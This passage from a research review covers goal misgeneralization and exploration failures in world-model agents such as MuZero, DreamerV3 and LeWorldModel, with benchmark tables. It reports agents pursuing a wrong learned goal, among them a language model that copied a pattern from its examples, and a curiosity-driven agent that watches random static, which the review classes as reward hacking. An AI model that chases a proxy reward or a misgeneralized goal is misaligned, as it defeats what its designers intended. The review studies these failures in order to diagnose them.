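Low reward in a new environment is not enough to establish goal misgeneralization, because the agent may simply have stopped functioning. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule with no goal behind it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × prior(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × prior(d),

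where R ranges over possible rewards and d over possible rules. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. In a small grid world, one policy went reliably to the place where the goal used to be. Its path was millions of times more probable under the goal explanation. Another policy got stuck when it started from a new position, and the calculation gave it only a 7% probability of being goal-directed. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers watch what the agent does.

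Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, for example after a little more training. One of their agents had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and learned to do this by following an expert bot. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed this bot around all the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, so it did worse than if it had got stuck and received almost none.

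*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) presents HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. Most of the alterations make a game easier. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one alteration stops the cars. In a study of 15 games with one alteration each, people's scores rose on 13, fell slightly on one, and fell more clearly on Ms. Pacman, where the maze had changed. The trained agents lost much of their performance on most of the games. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn directly from pixels, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15.

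All the agents in these tests either had no world model (model-free) or received a description of the objects on the screen (object-centric). Blüml and colleagues discuss Dreamer but did not test it.

Blüml and colleagues describe the agents as misaligned, but the agents' scores don't establish that any of them had a wrong goal. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents learn to infer the ball's height from the paddle. When the researchers froze the paddle as the ball approached the agent, performance fell. The agent may still have had the goal of returning the ball but been unable to locate it, which would be a capability failure caused by a shortcut in perception.

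### The missing tests on Dreamer, MuZero and AlphaZero

Nobody appears to have published a test like CoinRun's moved-coin test on Dreamer, MuZero or AlphaZero, so the evidence for this part of the analogy comes from other agents.

In the closest study, *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, including CoinRun. On new levels it did better than a similar agent without a world model, and after 30 million frames it beat the best earlier results, which had taken other agents 200 million. But the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so an agent that had learned only to run right in CoinRun would also have done well.

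*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) compares AlphaZero's value estimates with the true values in a game small enough to solve completely. AlphaZero played optimally, but its estimates were poor for positions it had rarely or never visited. In some positions, its policy network chose a winning move while its value network predicted a loss. These errors are generalization failures, but they do not suggest that AlphaZero had learned a different goal.

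### Where a wrong goal could sit

The policy and value function can also learn different goals. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had an actor and a critic, as Dreamer does, and the actor learned to go right while the critic learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic still gave its highest values to standing just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through it in all 114 cases.

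DreamerV3 has a third place for such an error, its reward predictor, which could learn to output 10 points for touching the end wall, with or without a coin. In training, this would mislead the critic and the actor. After training, only the actor chooses actions, so an error confined to the reward predictor or the critic would have no further effect. MuZero's search still uses the predicted rewards, the values and the policy prior to choose every move after training. If a MuZero agent ran past a moved coin, researchers could replace its prior with a uniform one and see whether it still ran past the coin.

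A better world model would not correct this kind of error. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner with a learned transition model and a learned reward model. Improving the transition model would probably make the planner more competent in new situations, but if the reward model is biased, the planner would use that competence to pursue the wrong goal.

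In LeWorldModel, a wrong goal could come only from the encoder, the predictor or the data from which both learned. Suppose it learned from CoinRun recordings that always showed the coin beside the end wall. The encoder might then represent the coin and the wall as a single feature that depends mostly on the wall. If a user supplied a goal picture of the player touching a coin halfway through a level, the picture's embedding could lie close to those of pictures taken at the end wall, and the planner would competently steer the player to the wall. New colors or other changes in appearance could distort the goal in a similar way.

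Goal misgeneralization can occur without a reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a computer evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. In each example, the computer asked for the two unknown values before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It had learned to produce a question first from the examples alone.

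Gopher produces its responses directly, as a policy does, whereas LeWorldModel never learns which actions to output. Joint-embedding planners such as LeWAM and PRISM do learn to propose actions, so they are more exposed to goal misgeneralization. If they learned from Push-T recordings, their proposals would tend to lead toward the block, because the recorded agents went there. The prior that keeps a search away from model errors could therefore also keep it close to an old goal.

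Planners that set their own intermediate targets could also go wrong when setting them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relates invalid targets to goal misgeneralization and uses a learned estimator to reject targets the agent cannot reach. LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC avoid this problem because a person chooses their goal images.

### New goals in familiar environments

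In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a world model trained on recordings of one task can support a different task in the same environment. They built eight variants of four standard tasks without changing the physics or the objects. Statistical checks confirmed that the positions, angles and actions in each variant were individually common in the training data, but their combinations were often rare. In the Push-T recordings, for example, an agent far from the block is usually heading toward it. In Avoid-T, the agent must reach a corner region without touching the block, so it has to head elsewhere from similar positions.

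The benchmark covers five models that plan from images. LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and the Sensorimotor World Model are joint-embedding models, while DriftWorld and IRASim are generative models, which predict future images. The Sensorimotor World Model has the same encoder and predictor design as LeWorldModel, but its training uses a network that predicts the action from two successive embeddings, rather than pushing the embeddings toward a Gaussian. As a control, Nam and colleagues also trained predictors that read the true positions and angles from the simulator, with no encoder. All of these models planned with the CEM settings described earlier for LeWorldModel on Push-T, and had at most 50 environment steps, or two rounds of planning, to reach the goal.

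The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, with the four original tasks in bold. The last column is for the control whose predictor has LeWorldModel's design.

| Task | What the agent must do | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-Room** | go through a door to a target | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 100 |
| TR-Route | follow a triangular route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 |
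| **Push-T** | push the block into place | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 93 |
| Avoid-T | reach a corner, avoid the block | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Stack-T | place the block on the target, upside down | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 71 |
| Push-T Antigoal | push the block away from the target | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 81 |
| **Insert-Peg** | put a peg into a slot | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 74 |
| Avoid-Peg | move around the box, avoid the peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 92 |
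| Extract-Peg | pull the peg out and move it | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17 |
| **Cube** | pick up and move a cube | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 30 |
| Cube-Hop | move the gripper without the cube | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 95 |
| Cube-Diagonal | grip the cube by opposite edges | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 19 |

On Avoid-T, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 85% to 27% and DINO-WM's from 74% to 11%, while all three true-state predictors succeeded in 99% or 100% of episodes. The Push-T recordings therefore contained enough information to learn how the agent moves freely. The embeddings probably caused much of the drop, since the Sensorimotor World Model stayed at 85% with the same basic design. Being trained to recover the action may make its encoder represent the agent's movements clearly. LeWorldModel's embedding distance may give the agent's position too little weight compared with the block's.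 But the Sensorimotor World Model also reads one past frame instead of three, so the training term is not the only difference.

Prediction errors do not explain the Avoid-T results. Over five environment steps, LeWorldModel's error was 1.42 times as large on Avoid-T as on Push-T, and DINO-WM's was 1.14 times as large. The Sensorimotor World Model's error increased the most, to 1.59 times its Push-T level, but its success rate did not fall.

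The tasks that require contact are harder even with the true state. The true-state control's success rate in the table fell from 93% on Push-T to 71% on Stack-T, and from 74% on Insert-Peg to 17% on Extract-Peg. Over 25 steps, its prediction error grew 159-fold on Stack-T and 34-fold on Extract-Peg. The control has no encoder, so these errors come from the learned dynamics. Such ratios can mislead because some of the original errors were tiny. The Sensorimotor World Model's five-step error was 84 times as large on Cube-Hop as on Cube, yet its success rate rose slightly. On the original Cube task, four of the five image-based models did at least slightly better than the true-state control, so the controls are not an upper limit on performance. The models' embeddings may suit the distance rule better than raw positions do.

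### When a predictor ignores the action

Nam and colleagues suggest one way in which training on a single task can damage a world model. If a behavior policy π chose the actions in the recordings, the probability that state s′ follows state s in the data is

T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da,

where T(s′ | s, a) is the true probability after action a. This averages over the actions that the policy tends to choose in s. In places where the policy nearly always does the same thing, a predictor can fit the data well without reading the action at all:

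T̂(s′ | s, a) ≈ T^π(s′ | s).

The world model then predicts what the recorded agents would have done next, whatever action the planner proposes. In the extreme case, where the policy takes only one action π(s) in each state, the predictor T̂(s, a) = T(s, π(s)) has zero training error even though it ignores a. More recordings from the same policy would not reveal the fault.

To look for this collapse, Nam and colleagues replaced the recorded action a with each action a′ from a fixed set A and measured how much the model's internal representation φ changed:

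S(s) = (1/|A|) Σ_a′ ||φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)||.

S was lower in regions where the task strongly constrained the recorded behavior, such as the approach to the block in Push-T. This fits a partial collapse, but Nam and colleagues note that a low score need not mean a wrong prediction. For instance, an agent pressed against a wall stays put under many actions. The score also depends on the recorded action. If φ moves in exact proportion to the action and A contains −1, 0 and 1, then S is 2/3 for a recorded action of 0 and 1 for a recorded action of 1, although the predictor responds equally well in both cases.

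The true-state predictors succeeded on Avoid-T, which is evidence that the Push-T data do not make complete collapse inevitable. A model that has to learn its own embedding may still be more prone to complete collapse.

DreamerV3's world model also depends heavily on the agent's own behavior. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, froze the final world model of a trained agent and trained a new policy inside it from scratch. In the real game, the original agent averaged −5.5 points on a scale from −21 to 21, and the new policy averaged −20.9. New policies also did worse than the original agents in 23 of 26 Atari games. The Pong model produced consistent images under the original agent's policy, but the ball could disappear under an unfamiliar one. These results come from one training run per agent and don't isolate the effect of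 the model ignoring actions, since the new policy may have exploited other errors in the model.

### What an old goal would look like on Avoid-T

A planner with a collapsed predictor is unlikely to still have the goal of pushing the block. If the predictor ignores actions completely, the CEM search gives every plan the same score and settles on an arbitrary one. The recorded behavior exists only in the predicted states, and nothing converts it back into actions.

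A partial collapse can even push the agent away from the block. Suppose an agent moves along a line with the block to its right, and the recorded agents always moved 1 unit right from there. Action a actually moves the agent by a units, but a half-collapsed predictor outputs the average of the true effect and the usual one, 0.5a + 0.5. If the goal is 1 unit to the left, the planner solves 0.5a + 0.5 = −1 and chooses a = −3. The agent moves 3 units left and overshoots its goal. A Dreamer or MuZero policy, by contrast, stores the old behavior as actions and could carry it out skillfully in the new task.

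The low success rates on Avoid-T are therefore evidence of capability failure. Goal misgeneralization would require the agents to move competently toward the old goal, and Nam and colleagues don't report whether they did. They report success rates and prediction errors, but not where the agents went in failed episodes. Some misgeneralization could still have gone undetected if the encoder confused the corner goal with the Push-T target.

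Recordings of the failed episodes could show whether the planners were pursuing the old goal. Planners have no reason to touch the block in Avoid-T, so if they pushed it into its Push-T position more often than random plans do, that would be good evidence that they were. Push-T Antigoal is less informative because the block starts near its old target, so a planner that pursued the old goal and one that barely moved would both leave it there.

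## Exploration failures and gaps in the training data

The Push-T recordings had gaps because the recorded agents nearly always headed for the block. Agents that collect their own data can leave gaps too. They may settle into a mediocre routine before they find the reward, or a novelty bonus may keep them busy with something unpredictable that teaches them nothing.

### Stopping before the reward

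An agent can stop exploring because its model underestimates a good option. Suppose lever A pays 0.5 and lever B pays 0.8, but the model predicts 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B. The agent pulls A, receives 0.5 and corrects that prediction. Since 0.5 is still more than 0.3, it keeps pulling A and never learns that B pays more. Overestimates get corrected because they lead the agent to try the option, but underestimates keep it from collecting the data that would correct them.

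Sparse rewards make this worse. In Deep Sea, a standard test, the agent starts at the top left of a grid and drops one row per step, moving either left or right. The bottom right corner holds a reward of 1, but every move along the path to it carries a tiny penalty, so an agent that has not yet found the reward learns to avoid that path. On a 50-by-50 grid, random moves reach the corner roughly once in a quadrillion attempts.

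MuZero's search does little to help. The visit counts in its selection rule spread the search over the branches of the tree, but they don't record whether the agent has ever tried those moves in the environment. The search therefore gives a guess the same weight as a well-tested prediction. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, add an estimate of how uncertain each predicted reward and value is because of limited data. The search carries this uncertainty back up the tree along with the rewards:

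variance at step k = variance of the reward at step k + γ² × variance at step k + 1.

The agent scores each action a by Q(a) + βσ(a) instead of Q(a), where σ(a) is the average standard deviation over the simulations that passed through a, and β sets the size of the bonus. Suppose β = 1, lever A has a Q of 0.5 and a σ close to zero, and lever B has a Q of 0.3 and a σ of 0.6. Lever B scores 0.9 and lever A about 0.5, so the agent tries B and learns its reward. The agent also needs a separate policy prior trained for exploration, because the ordinary one would steer the search back to familiar moves.

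Ordinary AlphaZero failed on Deep Sea at every grid size, except in one run on the smallest grid, where the initial random data happened to contain a successful path. With the uncertainty bonus, AlphaZero and MuZero both solved the task, and the experience they needed grew more slowly than exponentially with grid size. A MuZero agent that used a similar bonus but did not carry it through the search solved the 40-by-40 grid in two of five runs and the 50-by-50 grid in none.

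Oren and colleagues also had AlphaZero write short programs in a language with a single instruction, and rewarded it only for correct programs. The bonus again greatly reduced the number of samples AlphaZero needed on the harder task. It worked better when novelty was measured by how often the agent had seen a program's inputs and outputs than by how often it had seen complete states. However, AlphaZero plans with the true dynamics, and the evidence for MuZero comes only from the small Deep Sea grids.

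### The noisy TV

Many agents explore by means of an intrinsic reward, which they calculate themselves and can add to the environment's reward. A common choice is the model's prediction error,

r = ||x_(t+1) − x̂_(t+1)||²,

where x_(t+1) is the embedding of the next observation and x̂_(t+1) is the model's prediction of it. As the model learns about a place, the reward there fades and the agent moves on. But if the environment contains a television showing random static, the error in front of it never fades, and the agent can collect reward by watching forever. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that this would happen even with a perfect model, because the expected reward would then equal the entropy (the randomness) of what comes next.

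The same study put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training the agents sometimes learned to reach the maze's reward consistently. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), researchers encountered this problem as early as 1991. One remedy measures prediction error only on features that the agent can affect, but it fails when the agent has a remote control, because the agent can then affect the screen.

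Watching static also harms the world model. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) used a 30-by-30 grid in which 450 cells show a predictable 200-pixel image and noisy cells show new random pixels on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the world model's average error on the predictable cells was 7.11 for an agent with a curiosity reward based on prediction error and 2.35 for one that moved at random.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies television watching as reward hacking, which fits the definition used here. The designer wants the agent to learn and rewards prediction error as a proxy for how much there is to learn. The agent keeps the error high by watching static, without learning anything. A joint-embedding planner with a fixed goal cost gets no reward for prediction error, so static cannot attract it in this way.

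### Rewarding disagreement in Plan2Explore

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built this idea into Dreamer. Their agent, Plan2Explore, has five small networks that each predict the next image embedding from the current latent state s and action a. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions,

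D(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ_k ||μ_k(s, a) − μ̄(s, a)||²,

where K = 5, μ_k is the prediction of network k and μ̄ is the average prediction.

Suppose a pixel on the television is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 however long the agent watches. Early in training, the five networks might predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and their disagreement would be 0.05. With enough data they all predict 0.5, so their disagreement falls to zero and the agent has no more reason to watch.

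Dreamer's actor learns to maximize D in imagined rollouts, so it can head for unfamiliar places several steps away. This greatly improves scores on some tasks. On a task of making a simulated cheetah run, Plan2Explore scored 784, while a version that could plan only one step beyond its stored experience scored 9.

In these tests, Plan2Explore explored for 3.5 million steps without any task reward. Sekar and colleagues then gave it a reward function, which it used to label its stored data and train a policy inside the model, without further interaction with the environment. Over 20 simulated control tasks, Plan2Explore averaged 564 points, compared with 489 for an agent rewarded for prediction error and 342 for one that had explored with random actions. An ordinary Dreamer agent that received the task rewards throughout averaged 695. The gap was much larger on some tasks. For example, Plan2Explore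 scored 183 on making a four-legged robot walk, while Dreamer scored 921. The tasks also contain little randomness, so they hardly test whether the agent would ignore unpredictable noise, such as static on a television.

The cheetah experiments also show that a world model trained on narrow data can work poorly for other tasks. Sekar and colleagues trained policies for running backward and for flipping in either direction, using data that a Dreamer agent had collected while learning to run forward. These policies did about as badly as those based on random exploration. Data collected by Plan2Explore was enough to train policies for all four tasks. Nam and colleagues found a similar problem with planners trained on recordings of a single task.

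### Embedding error as a reward in BYOL-Explore

*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent most similar to a joint-embedding model among those covered here. Its model has an encoder, a recurrent network and a predictor, and never reconstructs images. The predictor estimates the embeddings of observations several steps ahead, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the target embeddings. The error is the squared distance between the predicted and target embeddings after each is scaled to length 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce this error and rewards the policy for finding situations where it is large. The policy does not search with the model, so the experiments provide more evidence about embedding-based data collection than about planning.

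A larger version of BYOL-Explore beat human scores on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore. The standard agent did well on five of eight 3D tasks that require using objects in the right order, without the human demonstrations that earlier agents had needed. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of locked doors and traps, it visited more than 20 rooms on average with no reward from the game.

The embedding influenced what the agent explored. When Guo and colleagues replaced the learned targets with a fixed random encoding, the agent did as well as possible on a task that mostly required moving around, but failed on tasks that required handling objects. If a change barely alters the embedding, the agent gets little reward for producing it. Similarly, a joint-embedding planner gets little credit for a change that barely alters the distance it measures.

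Guo and colleagues limit their claims to environments with "fairly deterministic dynamics". *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) tested their agent, BYOL-Explore, in less predictable ones. In one maze, choosing to do nothing filled the agent's view with random pixels, and the agent chose it endlessly. In another maze, obstacles moved at random, and the agent rarely got past the second of four checkpoints. In Montezuma's Revenge without game rewards, the agent stopped making progress when the game was changed to sometimes repeat the agent's previous action at random.

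Their successor, BYOL-Hindsight, adds a network that looks at what actually happened and summarizes it in a vector z. The predictor f then receives z as well as the state and action, and the intrinsic reward becomes

r = (1/λ) × ||x_(t+1) − f(x_t, a_t, z)||² + I(z; x_t, a_t),

where λ is a weight and I measures how much z has in common with the state and action. For a television, z can carry the random picture, so the error disappears once the predictor has learned to use it. If the agent has yet to learn what a switch does, z cannot simply supply the answer, because the second term penalizes information that the state and action already determine. The reward for trying the switch therefore remains until the model has learned its effect.

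BYOL-Hindsight got through the mazes despite the noise and explored most of the rooms in the randomized version of Montezuma's Revenge. Without randomness, it did as well as the original agent.

*Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) proposes a simpler solution. Its training pulls the embeddings of neighboring frames together, so all the random pictures on a television should get nearly the same embedding, which is easy to predict. BYOL-Explore trains its encoder with a different rule, and BYOL-Explore's failures show that a learned embedding does not automatically discard noise.

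### What missing data do to a world model

A planner such as LeWorldModel avoids the noisy-TV problem, but it cannot fill gaps in its recordings. Hansen and Wang argue that such gaps are the main cause of the realistic but wrong predictions described earlier, which they call hallucinations. They distinguish three forms of hallucination. The encoder and decoder may turn an unfamiliar maze into one from the training data, keeping the player in the right place but changing the walls. The dynamics model may ignore the action, as in the collapse that Nam and colleagues looked for. A long prediction may also drift into an impossible event, such as the Pong ball that returns to play.

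The first form could affect a joint-embedding planner before it predicts anything, because it would start from a wrong embedding of the scene or the goal. Hansen and Wang's encoder and decoder reproduced familiar tasks with a PSNR of 38.3, but the figure fell to 17.3 on ten new tasks. The best of four encoders that other groups had trained on far larger datasets scored about 36.5 on both. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC use broadly trained encoders, so they may handle unfamiliar scenes better than LeWorldModel, which learns its encoder from the task recordings, though their predictors still depend on the robot data.

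Hansen and Wang developed three warning signs of hallucination, including the re-encoding test described earlier. Each had an absolute correlation of about 0.8 with the model's prediction error over 9,000 held-out sequences. This shows that a developer can predict where the model will fail, but not that missing data are the cause. Their experiments with different training data are better evidence of that. They added 50 trajectories for each of the ten new tasks and for ten familiar ones, retrained the model and planned with CEM. The scores below are averages on the new tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

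| Added data | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to trigger the re-encoding warning | 0.325 |
| Expert agents | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of the above | 0.390 |

Data from random actions raised the PSNR of the reconstructed images from 17 to 36, but lowered the planning score. The score may have fallen because random actions rarely earn a reward, which could have made the planner's learned reward predictor worse. A planner with a fixed cost function would not have that problem. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

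A real robot could not fill every gap in its training data. Nam and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, provided the data cover the inputs to each local mechanism. In Push-T, for example, this might mean recording contacts from many angles without repeating each one all over the table.

### When further experience corrects the model

If LeWorldModel faced the two levers, it would keep choosing A no matter how often A turned out worse than predicted, because its predictor is frozen. An agent that keeps training would at least correct its prediction for A. But it would not correct errors about places its planner avoids, as happened with TD-MPC2, or about imagined states it cannot reach, which may explain why DreamerV3's imaginary rewards persisted in AntMaze.

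Old data can also prevent an agent from adapting to a changed reward. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues trained agents to move a two-jointed arm to one of two targets, worth 4 and 2 points. They then lowered the first target's reward to 1 and let the agents train only in a small area around that target. An agent that used its model well would then have chosen the second target from almost everywhere outside that area. DreamerV2 and its predecessor PlaNet did not.

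DreamerV2 kept overestimating the first target because its stored experience still contained the old rewards. When Wan and colleagues cleared that experience, the agent learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else. MuZero had a similar weakness on a simpler task in *The LoCA Regret* (2020). It adapted better than an agent without a model, but much less well than it could have if it had made full use of its model.

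*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) largely solved the problem for DreamerV2 by discarding old experience only from the area where new experience had arrived. The agent then came close to the best possible score. These tests changed the environment during training. Correcting the model should be easier in an environment that stays the same, because the old data remain accurate.

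Some agents that predict embeddings collect their own data. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards in DreamerV3 and in two variants that do not reconstruct images, one of which predicts the next embedding. Curiosity-based rewards gave the best results overall, and DreamerV3 generally beat both variants. In Craftax, a game of gathering resources and making tools, the best agent scored 51% as high as one trained on the game's own reward. All these agents learn a reward predictor and a value function for each task, so the results don't show how a planner with a fixed cost function would use the data.

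In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) had DINO-WM improve its plans by gradient descent on the distance to the goal embedding. They then ran the plans in a simulator and retrained the predictor on what happened, which should have corrected any errors the planner was exploiting. Success rates stayed at 76% on Push-T and 80% on Wall, a navigation task, and rose from 68% to 88% on PointMaze. Even on PointMaze, the gap between the predicted and real distance to the goal did not shrink.

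A second method used no new experience and retrained the predictor on the original recordings, with small changes to the actions and embeddings chosen to make its predictions as bad as possible. Success rates rose to 92%, 96% and 98% on the same three tasks. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data were not necessarily the main problem. The predicted cost changed so unevenly from one plan to the next that gradient descent got stuck on poor plans, and the second method made the cost smoother. However, their experiment took its starting points and goals from expert recordings, so it did not test whether a planner could repair its model in places the experts had never visited.

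## Experiments on joint-embedding planners with fixed costs

A joint-embedding planner can fail to reach its goal because its predictor is wrong, because its embedding distance ranks outcomes badly, or because its search missed the good plans. New training data helps with only some of these faults, which may be why retraining on the planner's own results improved DINO-WM so little. Researchers can find out which fault caused a particular failure by restoring the simulator to the moment of the decision and trying another plan.

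### Three failed decisions on the Cube task

In Cube, a simulated robot arm has to move a cube to within 4 centimeters of a target. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined three failed attempts with LeWorldModel. For two of them, they found a plan that would have worked among those CEM had already scored, and ran both it and the original plan from the same state. They also encoded the final image of each run to get its real cost, the squared distance between that image's embedding and the goal's.

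| Case | Measurement | Plan that failed | Plan that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty embedding | cube's final distance from target | 10.00 cm | 1.49 cm |
| Faulty embedding | real cost | 207.37 | 345.24 |
| Faulty prediction | predicted cost | 2.87 | 55.00 |
| Faulty prediction | real cost | 227.16 | 81.32 |

In the faulty-embedding case, the failed plan had the lower real cost, although it left the cube almost seven times as far from the target. A planner with a perfect predictor would therefore still have ranked the two plans in the wrong order. The failed plan's outcome was also farther from the goal when Zeng and colleagues compared the full physical state of the arm and cube. This makes it less likely that the plan had a lower cost because it matched the goal image better in some other respect, such as the position of the arm.

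In the faulty-prediction case, the failed plan had a higher real cost than the successful one but a lower predicted cost. The model underestimated the failed plan's cost by about 224 and the successful plan's by only 26, so the search favored the failed plan.

In the third case, Zeng and colleagues changed how the images looked without changing the arm, the cube or the goal, and the attempt failed. They then restored the original look of the current and goal images for the first planning decision only, and the arm succeeded after 21 steps.

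These are three selected examples, and they show where a ranking went wrong but not what in the network caused it. CEM also executes the average of its best plans, so ranking these pairs correctly might not have made the attempt succeed. Zeng and colleagues give no predicted costs for the faulty-embedding case, so the predictor may have been wrong there too.

They also measured how common such reversals are. For many Cube images, they picked one image with a similar physical state and one with a very different state. In 45.51% of these comparisons, the very different image's embedding was at least as close to the original image's embedding as the similar image's was. Random embeddings would give about 50%. The rates on Two-Room, Reacher (moving a two-jointed arm) and Push-T were between 38% and 48%.

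LeWorldModel's planner succeeded in about 70% of Cube attempts despite this apparently very poor result, but the measurement differs from what the planner does. Zeng and colleagues scaled every embedding to length 1, which the planner does not do. Their physical distance also includes the arm, the gripper and the cube, whereas success depends only on the cube.

Changes in appearance reversed 19.58% of the previously correct Cube comparisons. The predictor test compared pairs of action sequences that lead to very different outcomes with pairs that lead to similar ones. Of the comparisons that the encoder got right from the real outcomes, the predictions got 14.47% wrong.

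### Moving away from the goal in Two-Room

A faulty embedding matters most when the goal is too far to reach in one plan. The planner must then use the cost to tell which intermediate states are closer to the goal. Singh (2026) studied this in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, using a reproduction of LeWorldModel on Two-Room. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

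The planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead, and even after 75 steps the predictor's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved, so the predictor was not the main problem. Singh then encoded images of the agent at many positions and compared the distance between embeddings with the distance between positions.

| Distance between positions | Average distance between embeddings |
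|---|---|
| 0–20 units | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

The embedding distance is nearly flat by about 80 units from the goal and falls beyond about 120, so an agent far from the goal can lower its cost by moving farther away. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent ended farther from the goal than it began. The planner reached every goal less than 60 units away, but only 6% of those between 100 and 140 units.

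The decline beyond 120 units is less than 4%, so some of the agents may just have wandered where the cost was nearly flat. Checking this would require comparing the real cost at the start and end of each failed attempt.

Singh then replaced only the cost, keeping the encoder, the predictor and the search. One replacement used a linear decoder, fitted to images with known positions, to turn each embedding into a position, and measured the distance between the two positions. This raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%, so the original embedding already contained the agent's position.

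The other replacement was a small network trained to predict how many steps apart two frames were in a recording. With this cost, the planner reached 98% of the distant goals. The network predicted straight-line distance less accurately than the linear decoder, but it better reflected the wall between the rooms, which the decoder's cost ignores. For pairs of positions the same distance apart, the network's cost was 24% higher if the wall lay between them, while the original cost was 4% lower.

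The results come from one simple environment, with one training run for each version of the model and 50 attempts per test. The learned cost was also much less successful on the model weights that LeWorldModel's developers had released:

| Cost | Reproduction | Developers' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Squared embedding distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 34% |

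Singh traced part of the difference to the step-counting network, which had been trained on encodings of real images but had to score predicted embeddings. With the developers' weights, its average error was 10.4 frames on real encodings and 18.0 on predicted ones. In the reproduction, whose predictor was more accurate, the two errors were nearly the same. Training the network on predicted embeddings as well removed most of the gap between the errors, but the 34% comes from that improved version, so something else must also have gone wrong.

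DreamerV3's reward predictor may have failed in the same way in AntMaze, where it gave high rewards to imagined states. Replacing a fixed cost with a learned one can therefore bring back a fault the fixed cost had removed. The linear cost isn't hand-written either, since its decoder learned from labeled positions, but it was less sensitive to small errors in the predicted embeddings.

Singh also compared four versions of the model. As embedding distance followed true distance more closely, the share of distant goals the planner reached rose from 14% to 80%. The published figures only partly support Singh's claim that success also rose as prediction accuracy fell. The least accurate predictor did plan best, but the most accurate one reached 26% of the goals, while another version reached only 14%. The four versions also differed in several training settings, so the comparison can't establish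 what made some embeddings better.

### Changing the embedding and keeping the distance

A developer can also leave the cost unchanged and train the embedding to suit it. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng et al., 2026) explains why an embedding can contain the block's position and still be useless for planning. Suppose an embedding has two independent numbers. One records the lighting and typically varies by 1, and the other records the block's position and typically varies by 0.1. A decoder can multiply the second number by 10 and recover the position exactly. But that number contributes only about 1% of the squared distance between two random embeddings, and the correlation between squared embedding distance and squared block distance is about 0.01.

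They found a similar mismatch in LeWorldModel. Most of the relevant physical state could be decoded from its embeddings, but the rank correlation between embedding distance and state distance was 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on Cube. For DINO-WM, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.46.

Their method, SCALE, adds a term to LeWorldModel's training objective. At each training step it samples pairs of frames, and for each pair computes the squared distance x between the embeddings and the squared distance y between the physical states. The added term is

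L = 1 − correlation(x, y),

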